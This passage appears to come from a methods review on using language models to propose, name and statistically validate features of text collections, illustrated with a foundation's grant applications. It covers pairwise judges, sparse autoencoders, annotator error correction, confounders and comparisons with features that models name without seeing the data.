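The model that then tries to predict the texts from their features is Llama 3.1 8B. The measure of its success is perplexity, which for a text of T tokens is

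PPL = exp(−(1/T) ∑ log p(xₜ | earlier tokens, features))

A perplexity of 20 means that the model's token predictions are, on average, as uncertain as an even choice among 20 tokens. At each step, the method adds the feature that most lowers the average perplexity over all texts. It stops when it has enough features or no remaining feature lowers it further.

This rule can work against features a model would expect. Suppose the second model, Llama, knows that 400 texts are grant applications and has an average perplexity of 20 on them. Telling it that an application states a clear budget hardly helps, because it expected one. If perplexity falls by 0.1 in the 396 applications with a budget, the average falls by 0.10. If 60 applications propose a school garden and knowing this lowers their perplexity by 3, the average falls by 0.45. Llama's prior is useful here because features it already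 assumes lower its perplexity very little.

But the rule favors features that affect many words, whether or not they matter to the analyst. A school garden changes the vocabulary of a whole application, while an earlier failure may take up one paragraph. If knowing about the failure lowers perplexity by 0.5 in 90 applications, the average across all applications falls by only 0.11. The rule would add the garden to the list much sooner, even if it had nothing to do with funding.

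Bravansky and colleagues tested the method on encyclopedia entries from DBpedia, *New York Times* articles and Amazon reviews. Each test set had 100 texts from each of five categories, and they used a simple classifier to identify a text's category from its features. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. For comparison, they gave GPT-4o 100 texts in one prompt and asked for 50 features, with or without an instruction to concentrate on topics. The table shows the classifier's accuracy with up to 50 features.

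| Source of the features | DBpedia | *New York Times* | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting, told to name topics | 99.5% | 73.1% | 73.6% |
| Direct prompting, no such instruction | 97.7% | 78.7% | 58.7% |
| Random sample of the proposals | 94.8% | 73.6% | 56.1% |
| After merging and the 5% floor | 98.7% | 84.7% | 68.9% |
| Full method | 99.4% | 86.5% | 76.8% |

The proposed features were no better than those from direct prompting. The results improved when the method then removed duplicates and rare features and tested the rest against the texts. This suggests that an analyst may gain more from better selection than from a better proposal prompt.

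Telling GPT-4o to name topics raised its accuracy on the Amazon reviews by 15 points but lowered it on the newspaper articles by more than five. The categories were mostly topics, so the instruction revealed what kind of answer would score well. Analysts who prompt a model directly can't choose the right hint if they don't yet know what distinguishes the items, and a wrong hint adds their assumptions to the model's.

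In a further test, the researchers extracted features from 1,000 replies that people had preferred to an alternative, without using the comparisons themselves. They checked how well the features predicted which of two replies people would prefer. On replies from Reddit, 14 extracted features predicted the preferred reply 65.8% of the time, and 14 features written by experts did so 65.9% of the time. With 50 extracted features, accuracy rose to 67.9%. On replies by AI assistants, even 50 extracted features (68.1%) didn't quite match the experts' 14 (68.9%). As with the online debates, a list drawn from general knowledge did about as well as the extracted features, since the experts had named qualities such as being helpful and factually correct. The researchers found some extracted features too generic and removed those whose scores barely varied between replies.

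In this method, GPT-4o's prior assumptions enter mostly through the features it proposes. The prompt suggests looking at tone, vocabulary, level of detail and suitability for an audience, which makes "uses a formal tone" an easy answer for almost any text. GPT-4o also marks which texts have each feature, and the prompt tells it to decide even when unsure, so the same assumption could lead it to propose a feature and then to find it. Selection offers some protection, since a feature marked on the wrong texts shouldn't help Llama much, but it can't add features that GPT-4o never proposed.

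### Comparing items two at a time

Arnaudo and colleagues avoid long prompts by having a language model judge read only two items at a time. The judge describes how the items differ and which has more of each feature. A second model call sorts these descriptions into a shared list of features. Each pair then gets a value for each feature, which is +1 if the judge attributed more of it to the first item, −1 if it attributed more to the second, and 0 if it didn't cite the feature.

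The statistical model assumes that every item has a hidden score on every feature. If Δ is the first item's score minus the second's, then

P(judge cites the feature) = σ(log(2 cosh Δ) + γ)

P(first item wins, if cited) = σ(Δ + β)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. The term log(2 cosh Δ) grows as the items move apart in either direction, so a larger difference makes a citation more likely. Each feature has its own γ, which represents the judge's eagerness to cite it. A single β captures any preference for the item that comes first in the prompt. The researchers also randomize the order, so that this preference mostly cancels out.

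When two items don't differ, Δ is 0 and log(2 cosh Δ) is about 0.69. A feature with γ = 1 then has a citation probability of σ(1.69), or 0.84, while one with γ = −2 has a probability of σ(−1.31), or 0.21. If Δ grows to 2, these probabilities rise to 0.95 and 0.50. A citation of the first feature is therefore weak evidence that the items differ, while a citation of the second is much stronger evidence. The absence of a citation is also informative, especially for a feature that the judge nearly always cites.

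Fitting the model means finding the scores, the γ values and the β that make the recorded comparisons most likely, with a small penalty on extreme scores. Suppose the judge cites "states a clear budget" in 84% of pairs at the foundation, but its preferences are inconsistent and split about evenly between the two applications. A simple count would rank this feature among the most important, but the model can fit the same comparisons with a high γ and nearly equal scores for all the applications.

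A reliability filter then removes features like this. It compares the variance V of a feature's estimated scores with ν, the part of that variance that estimation error would produce on its own:

ρ = (V − ν) / V

If the budget scores have a variance of 0.40 and error accounts for 0.30, ρ is 0.25. If the scores for describing a failure have a variance of 1.50 with the same error, ρ is 0.80. The researchers set the minimum ρ before fitting. In an extension of the method to essay grading they used 0.5, a minimum that would drop the budget feature and keep the failure feature. A second measure, κ, identifies features for which the comparisons estimate some differences between items much less precisely than others, for example because the judge rarely cited the feature. On the synthetic cover letters, the full method recovered all 16 planted features, including the three that direct prompting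 had missed.

The filter only catches habits that produce inconsistent winners. If the judge always credited the large charities it recognizes with a stronger track record, the scores would differ widely and consistently, and ρ would be high. The model could not distinguish the judge's assumption from a real difference between the applications. Removing the applicants' names before the comparisons would guard against this better than any threshold.

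The essay study gives a rough idea of how much citations depend on the items. Arnaudo and colleagues took 100 essays by English learners and 100 persuasive essays by school students, and had four language models judge 2,000 pairs from each set. In this version, the judge chose the better essay and cited its strengths. The researchers then predicted the citations in held-out comparisons, using either the essays' estimated scores or only how often the judge cited each feature overall. Using the scores reduced the squared error by 3% to 23%, depending on the judge and the essays. The judges were therefore responding to the essays, but the improvement was modest. The overall rate is not all habit either, since a judge should often cite grammar if the essays often differ in grammar.

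The same study found that the features changed with the essays. For the English learners' essays, the features that at least three judges shared concerned vocabulary, mechanics and organization. For the persuasive essays, the features that all four shared included control of the thesis and development of the argument. The researchers attribute this change to the essays rather than the judges' habits, but they also changed the prompts. For the learners' essays, they asked which essay showed stronger English proficiency and explained that the writers were learners. For the persuasive essays, they asked for the stronger argumentative essay and included the assignment. A model that had read only those instructions would probably have named much the same features, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the essays or the prompts caused the change.

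The prompts were otherwise careful. They named no features, gave no worked examples, and made the judge point to specific evidence before naming a quality. The method's drawback is that it needs many calls. With 40 comparisons per item, as in the essay study, the foundation's 400 applications would require 8,000 calls.

### Are sparse autoencoders good at finding the unexpected?

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that sparse autoencoders are especially useful for discovering unknown concepts. The two lead authors had developed HypotheSAEs. The paper followed several disappointing results for autoencoders. Kantamneni and colleagues set 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, and found that classifiers using an autoencoder's units did no better than those using the language model's original representations. When Wu and colleagues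 tested the detection of 500 concepts, four simpler methods, including just asking a language model, beat the autoencoder. Google DeepMind's interpretability team then gave research on autoencoders a lower priority.

Peng and colleagues point out that in all of these tests, someone had specified the concept beforehand. Autoencoders are at a disadvantage in such tests because their units hold less information than the representation they rebuild. In feature extraction, the analyst doesn't know which concept to look for and needs a list of candidates. An analyst can run a regression on 4,096 units, but not on every sentence that someone might write about a grant application. An unreliable unit also does less harm here. Once the unit has a name, an annotator can mark the texts for the named feature directly, and the analyst can test those marks and ignore the unit.

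Embeddings carry a prior too. The embedding model learned from other texts which differences in meaning to represent, and the autoencoder can only extract features from what the embedding preserves. An embedding of an application probably doesn't record whether its budget figures add up or whether it repeats phrases from the foundation's website. If either of these distinguished funded applications from declined ones, HypotheSAEs would likely miss it.

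That objection is sound, but this prior does less harm than a proposer's. It mainly causes omissions. The embedding model receives no information about the analyst's interest in funding, and it has no list of good features to draw on. A unit must be active on actual applications and help predict which ones won funding before GPT-4o names it. A feature that only three of the 400 applications have, such as "names local partners", would be unlikely to meet both conditions.

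The other objection, that a language model still writes the names, is harder to answer. Movva and colleagues found that naming lost no predictive power on the congressional speeches and lowered R² by 0.06 on the restaurant reviews. But a name can be wrong without predicting any worse. For example, GPT-4o might give the name "shows resilience" to a unit that is active on applications describing an earlier failure. If an annotator marks nearly the same applications under both descriptions, the two will have nearly the same fidelity and separation scores. The foundation would still learn the wrong lesson, and might start to reward confident language when candor set those applications apart.

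The case for using autoencoders is therefore stronger for choosing features than for naming them. Autoencoders also make the names easier to check, because each name comes with the 20 texts GPT-4o read before writing it. An analyst can read the same texts and write down a name before looking at GPT-4o's.

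## Testing each reported feature on held-out items

An analyst can name a feature from twenty texts, but twenty are too few to show how common it is or whether it is associated with an outcome. To learn that, the analyst needs to test the feature's final wording on held-out items. The foundation could randomly split its 400 applications into two halves, each with 100 funded and 100 declined, then extract features from one half and test them on the other. If a batch in the first half happened to contain three applications for school gardens, testing on the second half would show how rare such applications are.

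### From a wording to a result

Before the test, the analyst fixes the annotator, its prompt and the wording of every feature, because small changes to any of these change the marks. In *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026) had three models label the same texts under competing published definitions of concepts such as protest and hate speech. Switching definitions changed between 2.9% and 61% of the labels, depending on the concept and the model. Paraphrasing a definition without changing its rules changed 1.4% to 22.2% of them.

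An analyst who keeps rewording a feature until it passes can make almost anything pass. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) used 18 models to label data for 2,361 social science hypotheses. In 94.4% of the cases where the human labels showed no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant one.

A feature's wording also has to contain everything the annotator needs. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a codebook on credit-claiming whose coders reached an agreement of 0.78 (where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) after several rounds of training. Independent coders who had only the written codebook reached about 0.43. "Gives an amount for each main cost" leaves much less to the annotator's judgment than "states a clear budget", which doesn't define "clear".

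The annotator then marks every feature in every held-out application without knowing which applications won funding. An annotator who knows that an application won may mark it more generously. Deleting the outcome column may not be enough, since a reviewer's note or a file name can also reveal the result.

The annotator's marks first show how common each feature is and how much it varies. Suppose the annotator finds a clear budget in 388 of 400 applications. Two applications picked at random would differ on this feature only about 6% of the time. If 220 applications give measurable outcomes, two picked at random would differ on that feature about half the time. When a share p of the items has a feature, the chance that two items differ on it is roughly 2p(1 − p), which an analyst can calculate without any outcome data.

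When the dataset records an outcome, such as whether each application was funded, the analyst also compares the funded and declined applications. If the held-out half has the same shares as the whole collection, 35 of its 100 funded applications and 10 of its 100 declined ones describe an earlier failure. A gap at least this large would arise by chance about 0.002% of the time if the feature were unrelated to funding (p ≈ 0.00002). Measurable outcomes appear in 65 of the funded applications and 45 of the declined ones (p ≈ 0.0045).

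Testing many features makes lucky results likely. If 20 features are all unrelated to funding and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes a threshold of 0.05 is about 64%. The Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of any false pass below 5% by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025. That count has to include every feature the analyst tested, so someone who tests 60 features and reports the best 20 needs a threshold of about 0.0008.

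The correction can make the test miss real differences. At a threshold of 0.0025, "describing a failure" passes easily, but "measurable outcomes" fails, even though its validity in the full collection is 0.20. Testing on all 400 applications would lower its p-value to about 0.00006, but half of those applications were used to propose the feature. With 100,000 transcripts, by contrast, even a trivial gap can pass, so the analyst should also report the size of the gap, as validity or as a separation score.

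### When the annotator shares the proposer's prior

This test assumes that the items are marked correctly. If the same model proposes the features and marks the items, the assumption that led it to list "names local partners" may also lead it to count "we work closely with the community" as naming a partner.

Models used as annotators sometimes follow their own idea of a concept over the one in the prompt. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, shuffled the definitions in political codebooks, so that the label "rally" might carry the definition of a march. On reports of US protests, Mistral-7B gave the label that fitted the original codebook 55.8% of the time and the label that fitted the new definition only 10.75% of the time. Mistral-7B is small and old, and a familiar word with the wrong definition is an unusually hard test. But Casanova,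 Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, found a similar problem in nine models that labelled toxic comments. Definitions, examples and automatic prompt refinement corrected only 34.8% of the errors the models made when given only the task's name. A wrong definition changed the models' answers without lowering their stated confidence, so an analyst can't use that confidence to detect a mismatch. Mamaev and colleagues got better results with newer models. Switching definitions always changed more labels than paraphrasing did, by a factor of 1.8 to 7.0, so those models were responding to the rules.

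If the analyst knows how often the annotator errs, simple arithmetic can correct the share of items with a feature. Suppose the annotator marks a feature in 30% of the applications. It catches 90% of the applications that have the feature (its sensitivity), but also marks 20% of those that don't (its false-positive rate). If θ is the true share, then

0.30 = 0.90θ + 0.20(1 − θ)

θ = (0.30 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) ≈ 0.14

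The true share is about 14%, less than half the 30% the annotator reported. The annotator marked the feature in 120 of 400 applications, and about 69 of those marks would be wrong. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) traces this correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen and adds a confidence interval. Imperfect annotators overstate rare features and understate common ones. With the error rates above, false marks and missed ones cancel out only when the true share is 67%.

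The same errors also affect the comparison between funded and declined applications. If they are equally frequent in both groups, they multiply every gap by 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70. The gap of 0.25 for describing a failure would appear as 0.175, so the analyst might miss it, but the errors wouldn't create a gap where none exists.

Unequal errors are more dangerous. Suppose 10% of the applications in each group name a local partner, so the true gap is zero. The annotator finds all of these, but also wrongly reports a partner in 30% of the remaining funded applications and 10% of the remaining declined ones, perhaps because the funded ones are better written. It then reports one in 37% of funded applications and 19% of declined ones. A larger held-out set would only make this false gap look more certain.

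Baumann and colleagues found that such errors led to the wrong conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses, even with the best models they tested, which included GPT-4o. Missed differences were more common than false ones, and results near the 0.05 threshold were the least reliable. Newer models probably do better, but even highly accurate labels can lead to wrong conclusions. In one task, the labels had a weighted F1 of 0.96, yet 16% of the conclusions were wrong.

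### Spot checks by people and by other models

To estimate an annotator's error rates, someone has to read a random sample of the items. Error rates from a convenient sample can make the correction wrong (*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling*, 2026). The reader also shouldn't see the model's marks, because seeing them pulls people towards agreeing with the model. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports that its labelling form had this problem, since it displayed the model's verdict.

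Suppose someone at the foundation reads 100 of the 200 held-out applications and finds the feature in 14. Using those readings to correct the annotator's 30%, with the error rates above, gives a 95% confidence interval from zero to about 30%. The 100 readings alone give an interval from about 9% to 22%, so with an annotator this poor, the corrected estimate is less precise than the human one. The correction becomes worthwhile when the annotator is more accurate and the collection is too large for people to read.

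Baumann and colleagues found much the same for hypothesis tests. When they used only 100 human labels, the false positive rate stayed around 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when they mixed human and model labels without a correction. Statistical corrections reduced false positives but raised the rate of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points.

The correction can also fail. It divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, where specificity is the share of items without the feature that the annotator leaves unmarked. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the result becomes unstable when this divisor is small. Having too few human labels also makes the correction unreliable. In the study of recommenders, the specificity for one film catalog was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

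Human readers also make errors. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, labelled texts from 14 political science studies themselves and gave 13 models the same codebooks. Recent models agreed with the three researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another, and the models disagreed most on texts that had also divided the researchers. Clarifying a vague codebook raised agreement among both researchers and models. If the foundation's reader and its annotator disagree about "clear budgets", the wording may be unclear, and a second reader would help to check that. But readers can also agree because they share an assumption, as the Chapmans' clinicians and students did about what unusual eyes in a drawing meant.

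A cheaper check is to have a different model, preferably from another developer, annotate the same items. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) found that labels varied much more between developers than between models from the same developer, and that accuracy fell as disagreement among three models increased. Disagreement is therefore a good reason to have a person check an item.

Agreement between models is weaker evidence, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer an average of 60% of the time in one collection of tests and 42% in another, where chance would have produced about 13%. More accurate models had more errors in common. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that judges of different kinds and from different vendors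 also shared errors. Some of the human readings should therefore cover items on which all the models agree.

Raw agreement is especially misleading for rare features. If two annotators each mark three of the 400 applications, with no overlap, they still agree on 98.5% of the applications. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) found that three models given identical prompts agreed on nearly every answer for one rare category, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was low.

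### Patterns that come from something else

A feature can be real, common and correctly marked, yet be associated with funding only because of some other factor. Suppose half of the 400 applications concern health and half the arts, and the foundation prefers health. Health applicants give measurable outcomes more often than arts applicants. The table shows how many applications won funding.

| Field | With measurable outcomes | Without |
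|---|---|---|
| Health | 120 of 165 (73%) | 30 of 35 (86%) |
| Arts | 10 of 55 (18%) | 40 of 145 (28%) |
| Both together | 130 of 220 (59%) | 70 of 180 (39%) |

Overall, applications with measurable outcomes do much better, but within each field they do worse. The field is a confounder because it is related to both the feature and the outcome. Testing on held-out items doesn't reveal the problem, since a random half of the collection has the same mix of fields and would show the same misleading pattern.

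*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (Xu, Liu and Ai, 2026) gives an example from earlier research. Talk of national parks predicts a US politician's party, but largely because some states have more public land than others. The paper's method lets the researcher name such background variables, or covariates, before the extraction. It keeps the sparse autoencoder from HypotheSAEs and changes the regression that chooses the units.

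One version subtracts each group's average from the outcome and from each unit's activity. In the table, 75% of health applications and 25% of arts applications won funding, so a funded health application would count as 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 and a funded arts application as 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. The regression then compares applications only with others in the same field. It also gives extra weight to small groups so that large ones don't dominate the result.

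This works if a feature's effect has the same direction in every group. If describing a failure helped health applicants and hurt arts applicants, the two effects could cancel. For such cases, the researchers add terms that let each unit's effect differ by group.

They tested both versions on collections of congressional bills with known differences. When the relevant topics were rarest, subtracting averages and reweighting recovered the differences with an F1 of 0.53, compared with 0.23 for ordinary regression. When the differences reversed between two periods, the version with added terms scored 0.58 and ordinary regression scored 0.36. Each version did poorly on the other's problem, so a researcher needs some idea of which problem to expect. Showing the covariates to a language model and asking it for the differences scored only 0.08 on the first problem and 0.33 on the second, so mentioning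 a confounder in the prompt doesn't replace adjusting for it statistically.

There is less evidence from real data. Experts rated the features that only the new method had found at 3.10 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 2.50 for those that only the ordinary regression had found. But there were only five features in each group, and only two experts for each of the two datasets. The method also depends on the researcher's choice of covariates. The misleading pattern remains if nobody at the foundation thinks to include the field, or if the data don't record it.

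### Testing during the search

Sengupta, S I and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation*, have a model test and revise its own hypotheses in a system called ExperiGen. A generator proposes a hypothesis from a summary of the dataset and five random items. An experimenter then chooses the features and controls, has a model annotate whatever code can't count, and runs a statistical test. The generator uses the result to revise the hypothesis, because confounders often become apparent only after a first result.

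If the system makes T attempts at one hypothesis, it divides the significance threshold by T. With four attempts and a threshold of 0.05, a version needs a p-value of 0.0125 or less to pass. This corrects only for repeated attempts at the same hypothesis. Among 30 separate hypotheses, one or two could still pass by luck, so the researchers test the final list again on held-out data with a further correction.

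ExperiGen rejected one of HypotheSAEs' strongest findings, that "I ask unanimous consent" indicates a Republican speech. It found the same association at first, but the association vanished when it controlled for the session of Congress, and reversed in sessions with a Democratic majority. The phrase indicates that the speaker belongs to the majority party, and it seemed to indicate Republicans because 95% of the speeches came from sessions with a Republican majority. The paper is inconsistent about which years its speeches cover, so the direction of this result is more reliable than its size.

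On five standard tasks, predictions from ExperiGen's hypotheses were 10% to 12% more accurate than those from zero-shot prompting, where the model sees no examples, and few-shot prompting, where it sees three. With GPT-4o making the predictions, average accuracy was about 81% with the hypotheses, 72% with zero-shot prompting and 74% with few-shot prompting. On harder datasets the gain was about 5%. The gain over zero-shot prompting also varied by task. It was 13 points for spotting deceptive reviews but less than two for picking popular headlines, where the model did nearly as well using only its general knowledge.

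The statistical tests affected the number of reliable hypotheses more than they affected accuracy. On the headlines, replacing them with a simple accuracy threshold lowered accuracy from 65.2% to 62.7% and the number of significant hypotheses from 18 to 5. Flipping 20% of the annotator's marks at random lowered the number of significant hypotheses to 12. The experimenter also makes mistakes. When the researchers tested it on 20 hypotheses from published studies, ExperiGen's default model correctly validated 70% of the simple ones and 50% of the hardest.

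Controls can't establish that a feature causes an outcome. The researchers tested one hypothesis, about the layout of sign-up forms, in an experiment with a large company. Half of the visitors saw the old page and half saw one with the suggested layout, which brought in 15,100 sign-ups compared with 3,400 for the old page. The foundation can't easily do the same, because it would have to send its reviewers altered applications.

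Passing such tests also doesn't show that a feature came from the data, because a correct guess would pass too. In one variant of ExperiGen, the generator was given only the names and types of the data fields, and no items. It still produced five significant hypotheses about headlines and four about deceptive reviews, compared with 18 and 16 for the full system. The generator could presumably still learn from the test results, so these weren't pure guesses.

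Nor can testing recover what the proposer left out, such as the failed projects. The analyst can only collect more candidates and choose among them differently. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, studied that choice in a series of experiments whose criteria they registered in advance. Their hypotheses concerned the settings of small neural networks, not texts. Published tables already held the result for every setting, so the researchers could check each claim exactly. They scored a set of claims by

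R = ∑ (Tₕ − πₕ)

where Tₕ is 1 if claim h is true and 0 if it is false, and πₕ is the probability that a panel of other models gave it without seeing the results, adjusted for the panel's usual errors. A high R means that more claims were true than the panel expected.

When Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote ten claims directly, about 7.9 were true, and the panel had expected about 6.8. When it drafted 30 and was told in a separate call to pick ten that it believed but thought other models would doubt, about 8.3 were true, and the panel had expected only 5.4. The gain disappeared when it picked the most likely claims instead. The foundation could copy this method by asking for 30 features, keeping those that another model would find surprising, and testing them on held-out applications. This would be risky, since the main result covers one model and one benchmark, and much of the gain came from about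 ten recurring claims.

Showing models measurements before they made their claims had mixed results. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did better with the real results of 100 small experiments than with shuffled ones, so it was using the evidence. But on one of the two benchmarks, the share of its claims that were true was 0.50, down from 0.69 when it generated claims directly, and Sonnet's fell from 0.79 to 0.45. Sonnet tended to generalize from quirks of a single network.

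The researchers had earlier confirmed a benefit from measurement for Claude models in three registered stages, but then had to withdraw the finding. They had asked the panel only how likely an effect was to be higher and treated the remaining probability as the chance that it would be lower, although the panel thought most effects would be neither. Registering the analysis stopped them from adjusting it to suit the results, but it didn't correct a bad measure. An analyst who commits in advance to a vague feature and a biased annotator runs the same risk.

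## Comparing with the features the model names without the data

A feature that the model guessed without using the data can still pass every test on held-out items. Giving the same model the same task description but no items produces a data-blind list, which shows what it would have guessed. If a feature appears on blind lists about as often as on lists from the real extraction, the model may well have named it without using the data.

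### Running the comparison

The blind prompt should match the extraction prompt except that it leaves out the items. If the extraction prompt gives column names or mentions that some applications won funding, the blind prompt should too, and it should ask for the same number of features. Otherwise the comparison mixes the effect of the applications with the effects of any other differences. To measure how much the column names contribute, an analyst can generate another set of blind lists without them.

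Lists vary from run to run, so the foundation might collect ten blind lists and ten lists from the applications. The safest way to match differently worded features by meaning is to pool the features from all 20 lists and group them without knowing which list each came from. The groups shouldn't be too broad. If "admits that an earlier project failed" is put in a group called "describes past projects", a feature that came from the applications will look like one that was also in the blind lists.

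When there are equal numbers of blind and data lists, a smoothed ratio summarizes the result for each feature:

ratio = (data lists with the feature + 1) / (blind lists with the feature + 1)

Adding 1 to each count avoids division by zero and keeps a single stray mention from producing a huge ratio.

| Feature | Blind lists (of 10) | Data lists (of 10) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a clear budget | 9 | 10 | 1.1 |
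| Describes an earlier project that failed | 0 | 8 | 9 |
| Proposes a school garden | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Has a realistic timeline | 8 | 1 | 0.2 |

With a ratio of 1.1, the model's report of clear budgets is no evidence about the applications, though the feature could still be true of them. Giving measurable outcomes, for example, is more common among the funded applications, and it might have the same low ratio. The evidence that it is more common comes from the annotator's marks on held-out applications, and the model's listing it adds nothing to that evidence.

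The ratio of 9 means that something in the applications led the model to name failed projects. It doesn't mean that the feature is common or related to funding, so the feature still needs a held-out test. School gardens have a ratio of 2 from a single mention, which could easily be chance. Ten runs are enough to distinguish counts of 0 and 8, but smaller differences need more runs.

Ratios well below 1 are informative too. The model named realistic timelines without the applications and mostly stopped naming them once it had the applications. Either something in the applications led it to drop the feature, or other features took its place on a list of limited length.

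Reporting the ratio beside each feature keeps all of them. Putting the blind list into the extraction prompt and forbidding the model to repeat it would remove true features along with stock ones, and the model could still return the same ideas in other words.

### Blind features predict almost as well

Liu, Yu and He (2024), in *On the Role of Model Prior in Real-World Inductive Reasoning*, ran this kind of comparison on five classification tasks, such as recognizing truthful hotel reviews, funny Reddit posts and chest X-rays that show pneumonia. GPT-4o wrote five hypotheses about each task, either from the instructions alone or from the instructions and 30 labelled examples. When the hypotheses were used to classify new items, the best one for each task had an average accuracy of 68.62% without examples and 68.56% with them. A language model rated the hypotheses written without examples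 as slightly more novel, at 2.67 out of 5 compared with 2.45, so novelty ratings could not have been used to pick out the hypotheses that came from data.

Data helped more when the researchers used it to choose between hypotheses. In one version, they repeatedly told GPT-4o how accurate its earlier hypotheses had been and asked for better ones. The hypotheses' average accuracy rose from 62.12% to 66.76%, although the model had seen no examples. Adding examples to this version barely changed the average (66.68%). Most of the improvement in Bravansky and colleagues' results also came from selection.

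Two sets of hypotheses can be equally accurate and still be quite different, so these scores don't show that GPT-4o ignored the examples. Arnaudo and colleagues went further in their experiment on online debates, because they also measured how much the features in each set overlap. The debates come from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark any reply that changes their mind. In an existing dataset, each successful reply has a partner, an unsuccessful reply to the same post on a similar point. The researchers obtained features in three ways:

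- For the blind set, GPT-5.4 read two sentences about such debates and named 16 features for judging how persuasive a reply is. When it could choose the number itself, it named an average of 15.65 over 20 runs, so the request for 16 didn't force it to pad or cut its list.
- For the sample set, the same model read 752 pairs of replies, about 860,000 tokens of text, without learning which replies had succeeded. It named 42 features.
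- For the pairwise set, GPT-5.4 mini, a cheaper model, made 6,000 comparisons among 300 exchanges. After grouping, these gave 29 features of the replies, of which 16 passed the reliability filter of the choice model.

GPT-5.4 mini then rated every reply from 0 to 10 on every feature, a method the researchers call pointwise scoring. A regression trained on 400 pairs used these ratings to predict which reply in each of 800 held-out pairs had succeeded.

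| Source of the features | Features | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No data | 16 | 61.25% | 58.00% to 64.63% |
| Sample of replies | 42 | 59.88% | 56.50% to 63.25% |
| Pairwise comparison | 29 | 62.63% | 59.38% to 66.00% |
| Pairwise comparison, reliable only | 16 | 62.13% | 58.88% to 65.50% |
| Number of words in the reply | 1 | 59.25% | 55.88% to 62.75% |

All the intervals overlap. After reading 860,000 tokens, the model produced features that predicted slightly worse than those it had named without reading anything. The pairwise features did best, but they beat the blind ones by only 1.4 points. If the two sets' predictions disagreed on a quarter of the pairs, reliably detecting a gap that small would take roughly 10,000 held-out pairs. There was little room for any set to stand out, since reply length alone reached 59.25% and an older set of 3,205 hand-made measurements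 reached only 63.75%.

Predictive accuracy therefore barely separates blind features from features that came from the data. Redundancy separated the sets more clearly. The researchers measured it with the participation ratio, an estimate of how many independent directions the scores on a set of features vary in:

PR = (∑ λᵢ)² / ∑ λᵢ²

The λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the table of correlations between the features. For k features, this works out to

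PR = k / (1 + (k − 1)m)

where m is the average squared correlation between two different features. Sixteen unrelated features have a PR of 16, and 16 copies of the same feature have a PR of 1. The blind set had a PR of about four, which corresponds to a typical correlation of 0.45 between its features. The 16 reliable pairwise features had a PR of six to seven with the same scoring (a typical correlation of about 0.3), and about eight when the model scored replies by comparing them in pairs. The researchers rated everything twice and corrected for rating noise, which would otherwise make features look more independent than they are.

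The features on each list may explain this. The blind features include logical coherence, strong evidence, clear expression and a respectful tone. Good replies tend to have all of these, and a rater who likes a reply may score it highly on every one. The pairwise features include different ways of arguing, such as counterexamples, analogies, disputes about definitions and explanations of how something works, and a reply may use one without the others.

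Some of this gap may come from the prompts, however. The blind prompt asked for qualities that make a reply persuasive, while the sample and pairwise prompts asked how replies or exchanges differ. A model asked how such replies differ, without seeing any data, might have produced a more varied list. The experiment changed both the question and the data, so it can't show how much each contributed.

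Several of the strongest pairwise features also have close matches on the blind list. The strongest was the use of concrete illustrations, on which the successful reply scored higher in 60.4% of pairs. It closely resembles "concrete specificity" on the blind list. The next was a rebuttal that admits exceptions (59.6%), which is close to "nuance and balance". Counterexamples (58.1%) and analogies (57.0%) have no close match, so the model is more likely to have taken them from the debates. But guides to debating commonly recommend both, and a blind list of 40 features might well have included them.

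A blind list can also contain knowledge of the dataset if the model was trained on it. The debates are public and older than the models, so Arnaudo and colleagues checked whether GPT-5.4 mini had memorized which replies succeeded. They had the model judge 1,600 exchanges, both with and without naming ChangeMyView as the source. It was right 53.6% of the time in both cases, so naming the source didn't help it recall outcomes. The check didn't include the larger model that wrote the blind list. It also didn't test for general knowledge of what persuades people on Reddit, which a model could have without memorizing any particular debate.

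### Asking for the prior as a number

A blind list shows which features a model names first, but not how likely it would rate the others. A model might leave "names local partners" out of its top ten and still rate it very likely if asked directly. An analyst can measure this by asking the model about one claim at a time and recording its answer as a probability or a range of values.

Gong and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Exploiting LLMs for Automatic Hypothesis Assessment via a Logit-Based Calibrated Prior*, do this for correlations. Their aim is to help people who have thousands of correlations from a set of tables and need to know which ones deserve attention. GPT-4o reads a description of two variables, but no data, and predicts their correlation as a number between −1 and 1. The researchers don't just take the number it writes. They look at the probability it gave to each possible token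 at each position, and multiply these to get a probability pⱼ for every value rⱼ it might have written, such as 0.65 or 0.70. They then smooth these separate values into a continuous curve:

f(r) = (1/Z) ∑ pⱼ × (1/√(2πσ²)) × exp(−(r − rⱼ)² / 2σ²)

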